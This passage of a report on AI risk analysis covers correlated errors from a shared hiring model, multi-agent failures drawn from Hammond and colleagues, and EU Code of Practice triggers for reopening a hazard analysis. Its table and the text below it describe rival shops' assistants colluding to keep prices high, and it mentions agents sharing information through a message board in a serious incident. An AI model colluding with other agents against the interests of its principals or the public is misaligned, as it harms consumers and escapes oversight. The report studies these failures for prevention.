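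Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so every employer would have had good reason to reject them. The researchers also found that when each employer could hire only one person, the applicants who found work tended to get an employer they preferred if all the employers used the same model. A shared model can therefore benefit some applicants, but those it misjudges have fewer chances with other employers.

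An employer could test its own ranking thoroughly without learning whether other employers reject the same applicants. To find out, somebody has to run the same CVs through many employers' products and count the applicants whom all of them reject. A model's developer could do this for the products built on its model, if its customers cooperate. Comparing models is easier because many benchmarks already put the same questions to all of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that leaderboards should routinely track how much the models' errors overlap.

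### Agents that react to each other

Products can also fail together because they influence one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents go wrong, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. The examples below apply the paper's definitions to office assistants.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
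|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two colleagues' assistants correct the same spreadsheet and keep undoing each other's changes |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | A buyer's and a seller's assistants each hold out for better terms until the delivery date has passed |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete | Rival shops' assistants learn to keep their prices high |

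In the collusion example, each assistant may do exactly what its owner asked, so a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

Hammond and colleagues add seven factors that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information, find it hard to make credible promises, or face competitive pressure that rewards undesirable behaviour. They may also adapt to each other in a feedback loop. A small change in how agents are connected can alter the behaviour of the whole network. The correlated failure that Kim and colleagues measured is one kind of network effect. The remaining two factors are new security threats and "emergent agency", in which a group of harmless agents develops abilities or goals that no member has.

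The report mainly criticises developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon deal with each other. It catalogues possible failures and includes some case studies, but gives little idea of how likely each failure is. It also dates from early 2025, when it described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents shared information through a message board, has since shown that contact between agents can matter in a serious failure.

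An analyst of a single product can partly address these hazards without analysing the whole economy. In STPA, the analyst adds the other firm's agent to the diagram as another controller and asks what happens if both agents give instructions about the same price, file or delivery. The analyst can then test the assistant against a copy of itself, against another company's model and against an agent that tries to exploit it. The software firm can limit spending, the number of messages and automatic price changes. A slow rise in prices across a whole market is outside its control, so a competition authority or the marketplace operator would have to look for it.

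### When to reopen the analysis

A boundary that passes all these checks may be wrong a few months later. While they still remember why they drew it where they did, analysts should therefore record the events that would make them reconsider it.

The EU Code of Practice has rules that can serve as a template for deciding when to reopen a hazard analysis. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, Measure 7.2 requires a provider to justify why the systemic risks from its model are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The table compares Measure 7.6's examples of such grounds with events that should reopen the analysis of the office assistant.

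| Event | What to reconsider | Ground in Measure 7.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool or a larger computing budget | The assumed surroundings | Changed affordances |
| The developer trains the model further | Earlier test results and the list of hazards | Changed capabilities or propensities |
| Customers adopt a use that nobody listed | The uses | Changed use |
| Other firms' agents start to deal with the assistant | The object and its surroundings | Probably changed use or integrations |
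| An incident or near miss occurs, here or with a similar model | Whichever decision kept it outside | Serious incident or near miss |
| A condition that the analysts relied on fails | The hazards it was holding back | A listed condition has occurred, if the provider listed it |
| A back-test or second team finds a hazard outside the boundary | The object, the uses or the harms | Evidence that the assessment is materially inaccurate |
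| A supplier leaves or a new law changes someone's duties | Who analyses what | None |

The deadlines depend on the cause. If the provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For other events, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. A provider must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it in that group within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model the provider has already assessed.

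Measure 1.3 applies the same idea to the provider's safety framework as a whole. The provider must review the framework every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or earlier if it has grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. The review must consider how the provider expects to develop and release its models, and how it expects people to use them, over the next 12 months. The review can therefore lead the provider to widen the boundary before anything has gone wrong.

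These rules have two weaknesses as triggers. The word "materially" leaves the first judgement to the provider, which has a reason to regard a change as minor. As with the Code's testing rule, a provider that doesn't look for new uses will also rarely have to react to them. A software firm could make its own trigger more precise by checking 1,000 conversations a month, with its customers' consent, and reopening the analysis if more than 10 fall outside the listed uses. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but the firm can't quietly reinterpret it later.

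Incidents alone seem to be a weak prompt for updating a risk analysis. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, of 1,049 incidents involving a type of risk the company had not already disclosed, only 99 (9%) led to disclosure by the company's next regular filing. Financial filings may change more slowly than engineering documents, but the low rate is a good reason to give a named person a deadline for reopening the analysis when a trigger occurs.
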